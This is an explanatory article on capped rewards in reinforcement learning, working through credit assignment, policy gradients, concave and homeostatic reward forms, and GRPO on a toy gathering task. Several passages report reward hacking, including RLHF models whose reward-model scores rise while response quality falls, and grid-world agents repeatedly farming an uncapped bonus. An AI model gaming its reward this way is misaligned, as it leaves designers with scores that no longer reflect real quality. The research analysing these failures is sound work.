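# When a Capped Reward Is Reached: Which Behaviours Stop Being Reinforced, and Whether the Agent Stops

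## Capped rewards, policies and credit assignment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error from the points it receives, its *reward*. A reward is *capped* if it stops growing once the agent has achieved a stated amount, the *target*, and does not fall if the agent goes further. For example, a designer might give the agent one point for each of the first three units of some material it gathers and nothing for a fourth. Whatever the agent does towards the goal after meeting the target, such as gathering a fourth unit, is *excess behaviour*.

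An agent trained with a capped reward may learn to gather three units and stop. Another may learn to gather three units but nothing definite about what to do next, so its behaviour after the third unit depends on accidents of training and can change with its environment. Both agents earn the maximum reward in training, so a designer who looks only at the score cannot tell them apart.

### The vocabulary, on one small task

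In a small version of the task, the agent has six steps. At each step it either waits or gathers one unit, and gathering always succeeds. One run through the six steps is an *episode*, written as the sequence $s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, s_6, a_6, r_6$ of situations, actions and rewards. The reward $r_t$ follows the action at step $t$ and is 1 if that action gathers the first, second or third unit, and 0 otherwise.

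The *policy* is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, $\pi(a \mid s)$. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities, so the same weights determine what the agent does when it has one unit and when it has five.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, $G = r_1 + \dots + r_6$. For an agent that gathers $n$ units, it is $\min(n, 3)$. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which the examples here leave out. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the aim of learning as a policy with the highest expected return. By that definition, many policies are optimal in the capped task. Six choices between gathering and waiting make 64 possible sequences, of which 42 collect all three points. Only 20 of those 42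 stop at exactly three units. Some classical algorithms are proven to reach an optimal policy under mild conditions. In the capped task, such a proof guarantees that the agent will learn to collect all three points, but not whether it will gather a fourth unit, because policies that do and policies that don't are equally optimal.

The *return-to-go* is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, $G_t = r_t + \dots + r_6$. An agent that gathers, waits, gathers three more times and waits again receives rewards of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so its return-to-go at each step is 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. Once it holds three units, its return-to-go stays at zero whatever it does. Many learning algorithms judge an action by its return-to-go, because an action cannot affect rewards that arrived before it. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of the company's teaching pages on the subject, proves that actions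 should not be reinforced for rewards already obtained. In the capped task, gathering a fourth unit should therefore get no credit for the rewards from the first three.

The *value* of a situation is the return-to-go the agent can expect from it under its current policy, $v(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. The value of an action is the same expectation given that the agent takes that action first, $q(s, a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$. Suppose an untrained agent gathers or waits with equal probability and has one step left. With two units in hand, gathering is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, so the situation is worth one half. With three units in hand, gathering, waiting and the situation itself are all worth 0.

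Raw rewards make a poor teaching signal because even a mediocre action earns some reward in a situation where rewards are plentiful. Most algorithms therefore subtract a *baseline*, $b(s)$, the reward expected in that situation, and learn from the difference, called the action's *advantage*. When the baseline is the situation's value, the advantage is $A(s, a) = q(s, a) - v(s)$. The sign of the advantage matters most. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the rule for any score used this way, which is that a positive score changes the network to make the action more likely and a negative score makes it less likely. A score of zero leaves the action's likelihood unchanged.

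All of this applies beyond toy tasks. In lecture slides for the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert notes that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learn through these same algorithms, with rewards from a program that checks answers in mathematics or code. A checker that gives one point for a right answer and no other reward is a capped reward, and any work the model does after reaching the right answer is excess behaviour.

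*Credit assignment* is the part of a learning algorithm that determines which past actions a reward makes more or less likely. Marvin Minsky raised the problem in 1961, remarking that every success has a vast number of internal decisions behind it. Pignatelli and colleagues write any solution as a function $K(c, a, g)$, which takes a context, an action and a goal and returns a measure of the action's influence on the goal. The advantage is one of several such measures. In practice, an algorithm must estimate influence from a limited number of episodes, with feedback that is often late and noisy, so it can credit an action for an outcome that was due to luck.

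The first illustration from Pignatelli and colleagues shows most of the difficulty with caps. An agent makes several choices in a row, but the first alone determines whether it reaches a rewarded square. Any policy that gets the first choice right is optimal, whatever it does afterwards. The later actions all deserve equal credit, because any alternative would have led to the same reward. Actions that lead to the same expected reward are *tied*. The three-unit task has the same structure, except that the outcome is settled when the agent gathers the third unit. From then on, gathering and waiting are tied. Pignatelli and colleagues conclude that credit carries more information than optimality, since it also measures how necessary an action was to the result. For example, gathering a fourth unit in the capped task is optimal but completely unnecessary.

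### Punished, unreinforced and abandoned behaviour

Most confusion about caps starts because everyday talk about reward tends to conflate three facts about an action. An action is *punished* when the designer attaches a negative reward to it, *unreinforced* when learning from the reward does nothing to raise its probability, and *abandoned* when the policy gives it a probability at or near zero. The first is a fact about the reward, the second about the update, and the third about behaviour. By definition, a cap does not punish excess behaviour, but we still need to find out whether the agent abandons it.

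The coin-tossing agent with one step left shows that capped rewards, policies and credit assignment are only loosely connected. For comparison, the table also includes a reward that deducts one point for a fourth unit.

| Situation | Action | Reward | Baseline | Advantage | Effect on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units held | gather | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | rises |
| Two units held | wait | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | falls |
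| Three units held, capped reward | gather | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Three units held, capped reward | wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Three units held, penalty for a fourth | gather | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | falls |
| Three units held, penalty for a fourth | wait | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | rises |

Waiting earns zero in all three cases in the table, but its probability falls in one, rises in another and stays the same in the third. A reward of zero makes an action less likely when the agent could have expected more, and more likely when it could have expected less. Once the agent has reached the target under a cap, it can expect only zero whatever it does, so the probability of waiting doesn't change.

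This follows because the probabilities in a policy must add up to one in any situation, $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 1$, so an action can become rarer only if another becomes more common. Suppose training has left the agent with a 90 per cent probability of gathering again when it already holds three units, a tendency carried over from earlier in the episode, when gathering was rewarded. That probability can fall only if waiting becomes more likely, and the reward is no higher for waiting than for gathering. Other things, such as noise in the updates, may change the probability, but the reward by itself does not.

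Now suppose that once the agent holds three units, it can also sweep the floor for one point. With one step left, its policy gathers with probability 0.8, waits with probability 0.1 and sweeps with probability 0.1, so the baseline is 0.1. Sweeping has an advantage of +0.9, while gathering and waiting each have an advantage of −0.1. Gathering still earns zero and carries no penalty, but the reward for sweeping has raised the baseline above zero. Gathering will therefore become rarer with further training, and the agent may eventually stop doing it altogether.

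Punishing an action does not guarantee that the agent will stop taking it either. If an agent on its last step loses one point for gathering a fourth unit and two for waiting, and it chooses between them by coin toss, its expected loss is 1.5 points. Gathering is half a point better than that average, so training makes it more common even though it is punished.

### Two readings of reward

The terms so far describe what happens to a policy during training. They don't determine how best to describe the trained agent, and researchers interpret the word "reward" in two ways when describing it.

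On one reading, the trained agent pursues reward. The field's formal language lends itself to this reading. Pignatelli and colleagues adopt the reward hypothesis, which holds that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. They define a goal as an ordering of possible histories, in which one history can rank above or equal to another. They also distinguish a goal that the agent itself holds from one that a designer holds while a separate agent learns. On the reading that the trained agent pursues reward, the agent itself has come to hold such a goal, with reward as its object.

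Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives a behavioural test for agents of this sort, which he calls reward optimizers. An agent passes if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. It does not need an explicit representation of reward to pass.

Once a reward optimizer has reached a cap of three points, gathering a fourth unit neither raises nor lowers its reward, so a history with three units ties with a history with five. The agent will therefore not gather more for the sake of reward, unless it doubts that the first three units counted. Its behaviour in the remaining steps depends on whatever breaks the tie. In new situations its behaviour should continue to follow the reward. For example, if the designer raised the cap to five and the agent learned of the change, it would gather five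 units.

Turner argues for the other reading, in which reward strengthens whatever led to it. He describes reward as chiselling grooves into the agent. His example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste of a bite releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment picks out the thoughts and decisions responsible for the bite, which become more likely in similar situations. These thoughts are mostly about friends, pizza and the shop nearby. Thoughts about reward are strengthened only if the person was having them and credit assignment traces the reward to them. Similarly, a robot that receives reward for putting trash in a can may acquire something like a rule for grabbing trash that appears near the centre of its view.

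He has since narrowed the claim. He originally wrote that in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly in the direction that raises expected return, reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as untrue in general and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't use a model of the environment to plan ahead.

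On Turner's reading, a cap marks the point in the episode after which the reward strengthens nothing further. What the agent does once it has three units depends on which rule the first three rewards reinforced. The rule may be "if a unit is in view, grab it", which contains no count and will apply to a fourth unit as readily as to the first. If the rule depends on the count, the agent may well stop. Turner's examples include a learned thought with a limit in it, that one shouldn't buy pizza when "mostly full". Both rules earn three points, so the capped reward does not favour either.

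## How to write the reward, and when excess really earns nothing

From here on, the gathering task has ten steps instead of six but is otherwise unchanged. Gathering always succeeds, and each of the first three units earns 1 point. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 968 earn all three points, but only 120 of those gather exactly three units. As before, any policy that is certain to gather at least three units is optimal, even one that decides by coin toss whether to gather at each step after the third unit.

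Discounting gives the agent a reason to reach the target sooner, but not to stop there. If the reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^{t-1}$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, an agent that gathers at the first three steps earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 2.97, against 2.77 for an agent that gathers only at the last three steps. The best sequences therefore no longer include any in which the agent waits before reaching the target. But a reward of zero is still zero after discounting, so the agent's choices in the seven steps after the target don't affect its return, and 128 sequences tie for the best. In only one of them does the agent wait at all seven steps. Discounting lowers the share of best sequences that stop at three from about 12 per cent to under 1 per cent, because an agent that reaches the target sooner has more steps left in which to gather more.

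### Forms a cap can take

Several different rewards could be taken for a capped reward. The table shows the total each would give in the running example, scaled so that three units earn 3 points. The last two rows show rewards for relieving a need, which are explained later in this section.

| Form of reward | 2 units | 3 units | 4 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step's reward clipped at 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
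| Episode total capped at 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One payment for reaching three units | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concave curve, logarithmic above three | 2 | 3 | 3.69 | 5.08 |
| Need relieved, surplus ignored | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Need relieved, surplus counted as deviation | 2 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

Clipping replaces any reward above a ceiling with the ceiling. Clipping each step's reward at 1 has no effect on this task, since no step gives more than 1, and an agent that gathers ten units still receives 10. Clipping limits the reward for each step, but the total can still grow with the number of steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no time limit, a reward of at most 1 per step allows a discounted return of up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents in a small grid world a fixed bonus every time they did something such as pick up a key, with no limit on repeats. In one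 configuration, all 20 training runs produced agents that collected the bonus repeatedly, with about 297 pick-ups per episode.

To cap the episode total, the designer has to keep count. If $n_t$ is the number of units after step $t$, the reward for that step is $\min(n_t, 3) - \min(n_{t-1}, 3)$. If the agent can put units down, it matters what $n_t$ counts. If the designer rewards every rise in the agent's holdings below three and subtracts nothing for a fall, the agent can drop one unit and pick it up again for as long as the episode lasts, gaining a point each time. The formula avoids this if $n_t$ is the agent's current holdings, because dropping the third unit then subtracts the same point that regaining it adds. Rewarding each unit only once per episode also works.

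A single reward for reaching the target has the same effect on excess as a capped total, but it also creates ties below the target, so two units earn no more than none. The agent must reach the target by luck before it receives any signal. This is easy in the running example, where an agent that tosses a coin at every step gathers at least three units about 95 per cent of the time. If the target were ten units, the same agent would succeed about once in a thousand episodes.

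Thresholding scores can discard much of the information needed to rank a language model's responses. In rubric-based training, a judge model scores each response against a checklist, and the reward combines the scores. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, compared the judge's continuous scores with a version that keeps only whether each score passes a threshold. On one dataset, the combined reward put a whole group of responses in the right order for 75.3 per cent of groups with continuous scores and 31.4 per cent with thresholded scores. On a harder dataset, the figures were 14.9 and 2.3 per cent. Thresholding produces many ties, and the measure counts a tie as an error when one response actually satisfies more of the checklist. A designer who wants ties above the target should therefore avoid creating them below it.

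A concave curve has the opposite problem, since it has no ties. The one in the table gives a total reward of $3 + \ln(n - 2)$ for three or more units, so the fourth unit adds 0.69 points and the tenth adds 0.13. If the agent had something better to do, these small amounts would soon stop mattering. In the running example, its only alternative is to wait for no reward, so the single best sequence is to gather at all ten steps. Giving the curve an upper limit doesn't help, because a total of $4 - 1/(n-2)$ never reaches 4 but still rises with every unit.

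### Concave rewards for language models

Concave rewards are currently used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A *reward model*, a second network trained to predict human preferences, usually gives each completed response one score. Clipping the reward at each step is then the same as capping the total, because the episode has only one score.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should be bounded above, rise fast at first and then level off gradually, because very high scores can stop reflecting the quality of the responses and make training unstable. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, and had another model compare its responses with those from before reinforcement learning. Without a bound, the score kept rising while the trained model won a smaller share of the comparisons. A fixed ceiling, which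 gives a reward of $\min(r, 5)$ for a score of $r$, reduced the problem, and lowering the ceiling gave lower scores and better responses.

Clipping did not always help. When Fu and colleagues clipped scores to within one standard deviation of their running average, the model's responses became more than three times as long as before. After a correction for length, it won essentially none of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended instructions. One likely cause is that the ceiling rose with the average, so the agent never reached a fixed target. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on scores rescaled by their running minimum and maximum, which also move, won 67 per cent of its comparisons.

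The best result, 70.8 per cent, came from a sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the response's score minus the score of a reference response. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, and raising it from 5 to 6 adds 0.004, so excess still earns something, but about fifty times less. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid with its midpoint at 3, which comes close to a single fixed reward for passing a threshold. In this setting, it did worse than the gentler curve. It improved the model more slowly, and reward hacking set in later in training.

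Subtracting a reference response's score removes an ambiguity in the reward. As *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out, preference data do not fully determine a reward model's scores. People compare responses to the same prompt, so the data fix only the differences between those responses' scores, and adding 4 to every score for one prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. A non-linear transformation is sensitive to that arbitrary amount, so a ceiling of 5 might be strict for one prompt and out of reach for another. The paper proposes the transformation $\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, which follows from treating a response as either good or not good and taking the logarithm of the probability that it is good. This transformation also has diminishing returns and no flat part.

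Some designers flatten a reward mainly to protect a second one. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) note that when helpfulness and harmlessness scores are simply added, a high helpfulness score can mask a dangerous response. They borrow a curve from economics in which each extra unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the last. Above a threshold the reward grows logarithmically, and below it the slope is steeper than in the original reward. They applied the curve only to harmlessness, doubling the slope below the threshold. Excluding ties, a judge model rated the result better than that of an ordinary sum in 75 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness and 52 per cent on helpfulness.

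This is weaker evidence for flattening than it looks. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed only the logarithm, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly. When they removed only the steep slope, helpfulness dropped severely. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the shape of the reward below the threshold, before the agent reached the target.

Fan and colleagues also propose a form of clipping for each checklist item, with limits estimated anew from each group of responses. This stops one extreme score from outweighing the others. It resembles clipping each step of the gathering task, because the total keeps growing until the response satisfies every item.

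### Needs that are relieved and return

Hunger suggests another way to write a bounded reward. Food is rewarding to a hungry animal, less so to one that has eaten, and rewarding again the next day. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this into a definition. They describe the animal's internal state by variables such as glucose level and temperature, each with an ideal value, or *setpoint*. The *drive* is the distance of the state from the setpoint,

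$$D(h_t) = \Big( \sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n \Big)^{1/m},$$

where $h_{i,t}$ is the value of variable $i$ at time $t$, $h_i^*$ is its setpoint, and the exponents $n$ and $m$ control how sharply the drive grows with distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}).$$

The definition remains in use, for instance in *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression*, which applies it to nutrition in people.

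Adding up the rewards over $T$ steps without discounting gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = (D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T,$$

with $D_t$ short for $D(h_t)$. Each drive between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel, and the sum *telescopes* to the starting drive minus the final drive. A drive can't be negative, so the total can never exceed $D_0$. An agent cannot collect more relief than the need it started with.

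In the running example, let the setpoint be three units and the drive be $|3 - h|$, where $h$ is the number of units held. The agent starts with a drive of 3 and earns one point for each of the first three units. A fourth unit raises the drive from 0 to 1, so the agent loses a point. Keramati and Gutkin's drive works this way in general, and their simulated thirsty animals stop drinking at the setpoint because overshooting it is punished. Their drive therefore penalises excess as well as limiting reward. To get a true cap, the designer can replace the distance with the shortfall, $D = \max(3 - h, 0)$. The rewards are then 1, 1, 1 and zero for every unit after that, as in the running example.

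Metoyer's agents had this kind of one-sided reward. They had three needs, for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each need ranged from 0 to 1, and relieving a need already at zero had no effect. The drive was the sum of the squared needs. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive started at 0.75. Metoyer proves that no policy can earn more than 0.75 from these needs, whatever the episode length or discount factor.

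The total reward stays capped even when needs return. Suppose the gathering agent uses up one of its three units halfway through the episode. Its shortfall rises from 0 to 1, so it loses a point, and it earns the point back by gathering a replacement. It can repeat this many times without earning more than 3 in total. But if the designer rewards the replacement and doesn't penalize the need's return, the agent gets a fixed bonus for each replacement, like the one that Metoyer's agents exploited.

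A returning need may also give surplus units a use. An agent that holds four units when it uses one up still has three, so no shortfall appears. Without discounting, it earns the same 3 points as an agent that gathers the replacement afterwards, because only the final drive counts. Keramati and Gutkin show that discounting breaks this tie. For an agent that ends at its setpoint, the discounted return is

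$$D_0 - (1 - \gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots),$$

so any time spent in need lowers it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent with no spare unit that takes one step to replace its loss earns about 0.01 points less than one that stocked up. The fourth unit now has a positive value, although a small one, and the agent has a reason to gather it before it needs it. Metoyer's needs work differently, because they cannot fall below zero and relief does not carry over. Whether a surplus earns anything under a returning need therefore depends on whether the agent can store it.

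### Whether the agent can see how much it has

Keramati and Gutkin's learner observes its internal state as well as its surroundings, and Metoyer's agents received their three needs as input along with the image. Without such an input, a capped reward can reinforce excess.

Suppose the gathering agent can't see how many units it has or which step it is on, and has no memory. Every step looks the same to it, so its policy reduces to a single probability of gathering, $p$. With $p = 0.3$ it gathers three units on average, but it often gathers fewer, so its expected return is 2.44. With $p = 0.5$ the expected return is 2.93. Only $p = 1$ guarantees the full 3 points, so the only optimal policy gathers ten units. The fourth unit still earns nothing, but any chance of waiting after the third unit would also apply before it.

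In the basic task, seeing the step number would be enough, because the agent could gather at steps one to three and then wait. This works only if gathering always succeeds. If each attempt fails with probability 0.1 and the agent sees the clock but not its holdings, three attempts earn 2.7 points on average and four earn 2.94. The fourth attempt therefore adds 0.24 points on average, but it would add nothing for an agent that could see it already held three units.

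### When the fourth unit pays after all

Even an agent that counts perfectly can have a reason to gather more than three units. Suppose the designer gives 1 point if the agent holds at least three good units at the end of the episode, and nothing otherwise. Each unit spoils with probability 0.1 after gathering, independently of the others, and the agent doesn't find out which have spoiled until the episode is over. Gathering more than three units then raises its chance of earning the point.

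| Units gathered | Chance of at least three good units | Value of the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7290 | 0.7290 |
| 4 | 0.9477 | 0.2187 |
| 5 | 0.9914 | 0.0437 |
| 6 | 0.9987 | 0.0073 |
| 7 | 0.9998 | 0.0011 |

With three units, all of them must survive, which happens with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$. A fourth unit makes a difference only if it survives and exactly two of the first three do, which happens with probability $3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.2187$. The fourth unit therefore insures against losing one of the first three, and raises the expected reward by more than a fifth of the full reward.

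The value of each further unit shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. If there is no penalty for gathering, the best policy is to gather all ten units, while a penalty of 0.01 per unit would make it best to stop at five. The reward is capped at 1 point, and each unit raises the chance of earning it, so gathering ten does not show that the agent's goal is unlimited or that the cap has failed. The reward depends on how many good units the agent has at the end, not how many it gathers. By that measure, the agent has not yet met the target when it picks up its fourth unit, so gathering that unit is not excess.

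Extra units are valuable as insurance only because the agent must decide how many to gather before it learns which have spoiled. If units spoiled immediately and visibly, the agent could replace the bad ones and stop once it held three good ones. Further units would then earn nothing, as in the original task.

The same arithmetic applies when the units are safe but the reward depends on a sensor that may miss some of them. If the sensor overlooks each unit with probability 0.1, independently of the others, a fourth unit is again worth 0.2187. Doubt about the target has a similar effect. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the designer will ask for four units, the fourth is worth 0.1 and the fifth is worth nothing. But uncertainty makes extra units worthwhile only when they raise the chance of getting the reward. If the sensor has a 0.1 probability of failing completely and reading zero,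 and otherwise works perfectly, that chance is 0.9 with either three units or ten.

If agents that gathered four units earned the payment more often in training, then gathering the fourth earned more reward on average than waiting. The agent doesn't need anything like a feeling of doubt for this to happen.

A reasoning model that earns a point for a correct answer is in a similar position. Suppose its answers are right 90 per cent of the time, and a second check would correct half of the errors without spoiling any right answers. The check would raise the expected reward by 0.05. A designer who wants the model to stop checking needs to know how often the first answer is wrong, because a model that keeps checking may simply be responding to the reward.

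Checklists may encourage a similar kind of insurance. If a model can't tell which points a checklist will contain, adding another point gives it another chance to score. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), training on how much of the checklist a response covers raised the rate at which responses included desired content by 15.0 percentage points, and the rate at which they included undesired content by 3.2 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a related failure. Training on the sum of checklist points raised coverage but made responses less appropriate than the untrained model's, judged by separate criteria from physicians. Insurance may explain some of the extra content, but padding is not a sufficient explanation for the worse answers, since cutting their length by 42 per cent left their appropriateness unchanged.

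Excess can also earn reward when the capped reward is not the only one. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a constant bonus, $T$, to the drive-reduction reward. When the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint, and each portion moves the internal state by $K$, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by $T/2K$. It also has the same effect as underestimating the internal state by that amount, so the animal behaves as though it were hungrier than it is. In their simulations, agents with access to such food settled above the original setpoint. They settled because overshooting the setpoint carries a growing penalty that eventually outweighs the bonus. A capped reward has no such penalty, so if the designer leaves in even a tiny bonus for every successful gathering, perhaps one meant to help the agent learn the movement, the fourth unit and every one after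 it will still earn that bonus.

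## Which actions are reinforced after the target is met

Suppose the designer has removed every way that gathering extra units could increase the reward. The gathering agent can see the step number and how many units it holds, units never spoil, and a successful grab carries no bonus of its own. A fourth unit therefore adds no reward. Training may still make the agent more likely to gather it on a given occasion, depending on how the learning algorithm assigns credit.

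### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods change the policy's adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. That direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\Psi_t$ is the credit for the action at step $t$. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that action more likely. Statisticians call it the *score*, which has nothing to do with the scores a reward model gives. The algorithm can't compute the expectation exactly, so it runs some episodes and takes an average.

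$\Psi_t$ can be any of several quantities, including the whole episode's return, the return-to-go and the advantage. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a lesson on policy optimization, explains that they all give the same expected gradient but differ in variance, which is how much the estimates from a limited number of episodes scatter.

A single update is easiest to follow if each situation has its own two parameters, a preference $x_g$ for gathering and a preference $x_w$ for waiting. The probability of gathering depends only on the gap between them, $z = x_g - x_w$:

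$$p = \frac{e^{x_g}}{e^{x_g} + e^{x_w}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If the agent gathers, the score is $1-p$ for $x_g$ and $-(1-p)$ for $x_w$, so an update with learning rate $\alpha$ adds $2\alpha\Psi(1-p)$ to the gap $x_g - x_w$. If the agent waits, the update subtracts $2\alpha\Psi p$. Because each situation has its own parameters, an update at three units does not change behaviour at two units, whereas in a neural network with shared weights it would.

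### Credit from later rewards only

With return-to-go and an accurate baseline, gathering and waiting both have an advantage of zero once the agent holds three units. Both expressions for the change in the gap are then zero, so the probability of gathering does not change.

The baseline contributes nothing here, since the return-to-go is already zero without it, and it can do temporary harm. Most implementations train a second network to predict the value of each situation, and its predictions lag behind the policy. If it predicts 0.5 when the agent holds three units, either action looks half a point worse than expected. With $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, gathering once lowers the probability of gathering to 0.4875, while waiting once raises it to 0.5125. These outcomes are equally likely, so the error adds noise without favouring either action.

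### Credit from the whole episode

The simplest policy-gradient algorithm credits every action with the return of the whole episode. Suppose the designer gives a single reward of 1 point for reaching three units, and the agent then gathers a fourth with $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The credit is 1, the gap rises by 0.1, and the probability of gathering goes from 0.5 to about 0.525. If the designer instead gives 1 point for each of the first three units, the credit is 3 and the probability goes to about 0.574. The fourth unit adds no reward in either case. If the agent waits instead of gathering, waiting receives the same credit and becomes more likely by the same amount.

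These pushes cancel on average. For any policy and any situation, the expected score is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The first step uses the rule that the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to one. Now let $R$ be the reward the agent has already collected. It is a fixed number by the time the agent chooses, so it comes outside the expectation:

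$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,\big|\, \text{history up to } s_t\big] = R \times 0 = 0.$$

The result does not depend on the size of $R$ or on how likely the agent already is to gather. Suppose it gathers with probability 0.9 and $R$ is 3. Gathering adds 0.06 to the gap and waiting subtracts 0.54. The agent gathers nine times as often as it waits, but each wait changes the gap by nine times as much, so the average change is exactly zero.

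The cancellation is exact only for the parameters. The same two updates change the probability of gathering from 0.9 to either 0.905 or 0.840, with a weighted average of 0.8987. This small shortfall arises because the function that turns preferences into probabilities is curved, and it shrinks faster than the update as the learning rate falls.

The argument fails for rewards that arrive after the action. OpenAI illustrates this with someone who flips a coin each morning to decide whether to jog or go to work early. Knowing what happened the day before leaves the odds of a jog at 50-50, but knowing that the person went to work early rules out a jog that morning. A later reward can likewise carry information about which action the agent took, so it can't be treated as a constant.

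The table compares the last useful decision, when the agent holds two units and has one step left, to the same decision when it holds three. The designer gives one point for each of the first three units, $p$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

| Units held | Credit used | Change in gap after gathering | Change in gap after waiting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Whole return | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
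| Two | Return-to-go | +0.10 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Two | Advantage | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Three | Whole return | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Three | Return-to-go | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | Advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At two units, all three kinds of credit teach the agent to gather, at the same average rate. With the whole return, that average comes from large updates in opposite directions, which at three units cancel out on average. If an algorithm averages 100 visits to the three-unit situation before updating, the gap typically moves by about 0.03 in a random direction. These movements can add up over a long training run, but the reward does not determine their direction.

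An update in the training logs that strengthens a fourth gather is poor evidence that gathering again earns more reward than waiting, because the same algorithm would have strengthened waiting if the agent had waited.

### What the cancellation requires

The proof works only if the credit does not depend on the action the agent is about to take. Past rewards meet this condition, and so does any baseline that depends only on the situation, even if it is inaccurate. A learned value can break the condition when the algorithm uses it to evaluate the situation the action led to.

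PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm common in language-model training, usually estimates advantages partly from the predicted values of later situations. The simplest estimate is $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $V$ is the network's prediction. With plenty of time left, a competent gathering agent can expect 3, 2, 1 and 0 further points when it holds 0, 1, 2 and 3 units. A network that has rarely seen four units might extrapolate this pattern and predict −1. Gathering a fourth unit would then have an estimated advantage of −1, against 0 for waiting, so training would push the agent towards stopping. The push would fade once the network had seen enough four-unit situations to correct its prediction. If the network instead predicted too high a value for four units, training would push the agent towards gathering until that error was corrected.

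### Credit shared across a group

Reasoning models often learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which dispenses with the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes the procedure. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and a scoring program or reward model gives each a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each one and divides by the group's standard deviation:

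$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token in response $i$, meaning every word or piece of a word that the model writes, receives the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$.

If three of four responses are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of $0.25/0.433 \approx 0.577$ and the wrong one has $-0.75/0.433 \approx -1.732$. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) defines the standard deviation this way, dividing by the group size. A program that divides by the group size minus one gets advantages of 0.5 and −1.5 instead.

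The gathering task fits the same scheme if the designer pays 1 point for reaching three units and treats four episodes as a group. Suppose the first episode stops at three units, the second gathers all ten, the third gathers three, waits once and then gathers two more, and the fourth gathers only two. The first three episodes succeed, so each of their actions receives 0.577, including the seven excess gathers in the second episode and the seven waits in the first. If all three successful episodes reached the target at step 3, two of them waited at step 4 and one gathered. At $p = 0.5$, this group makes waiting at that step more likely because more of the successful episodes happened to wait.

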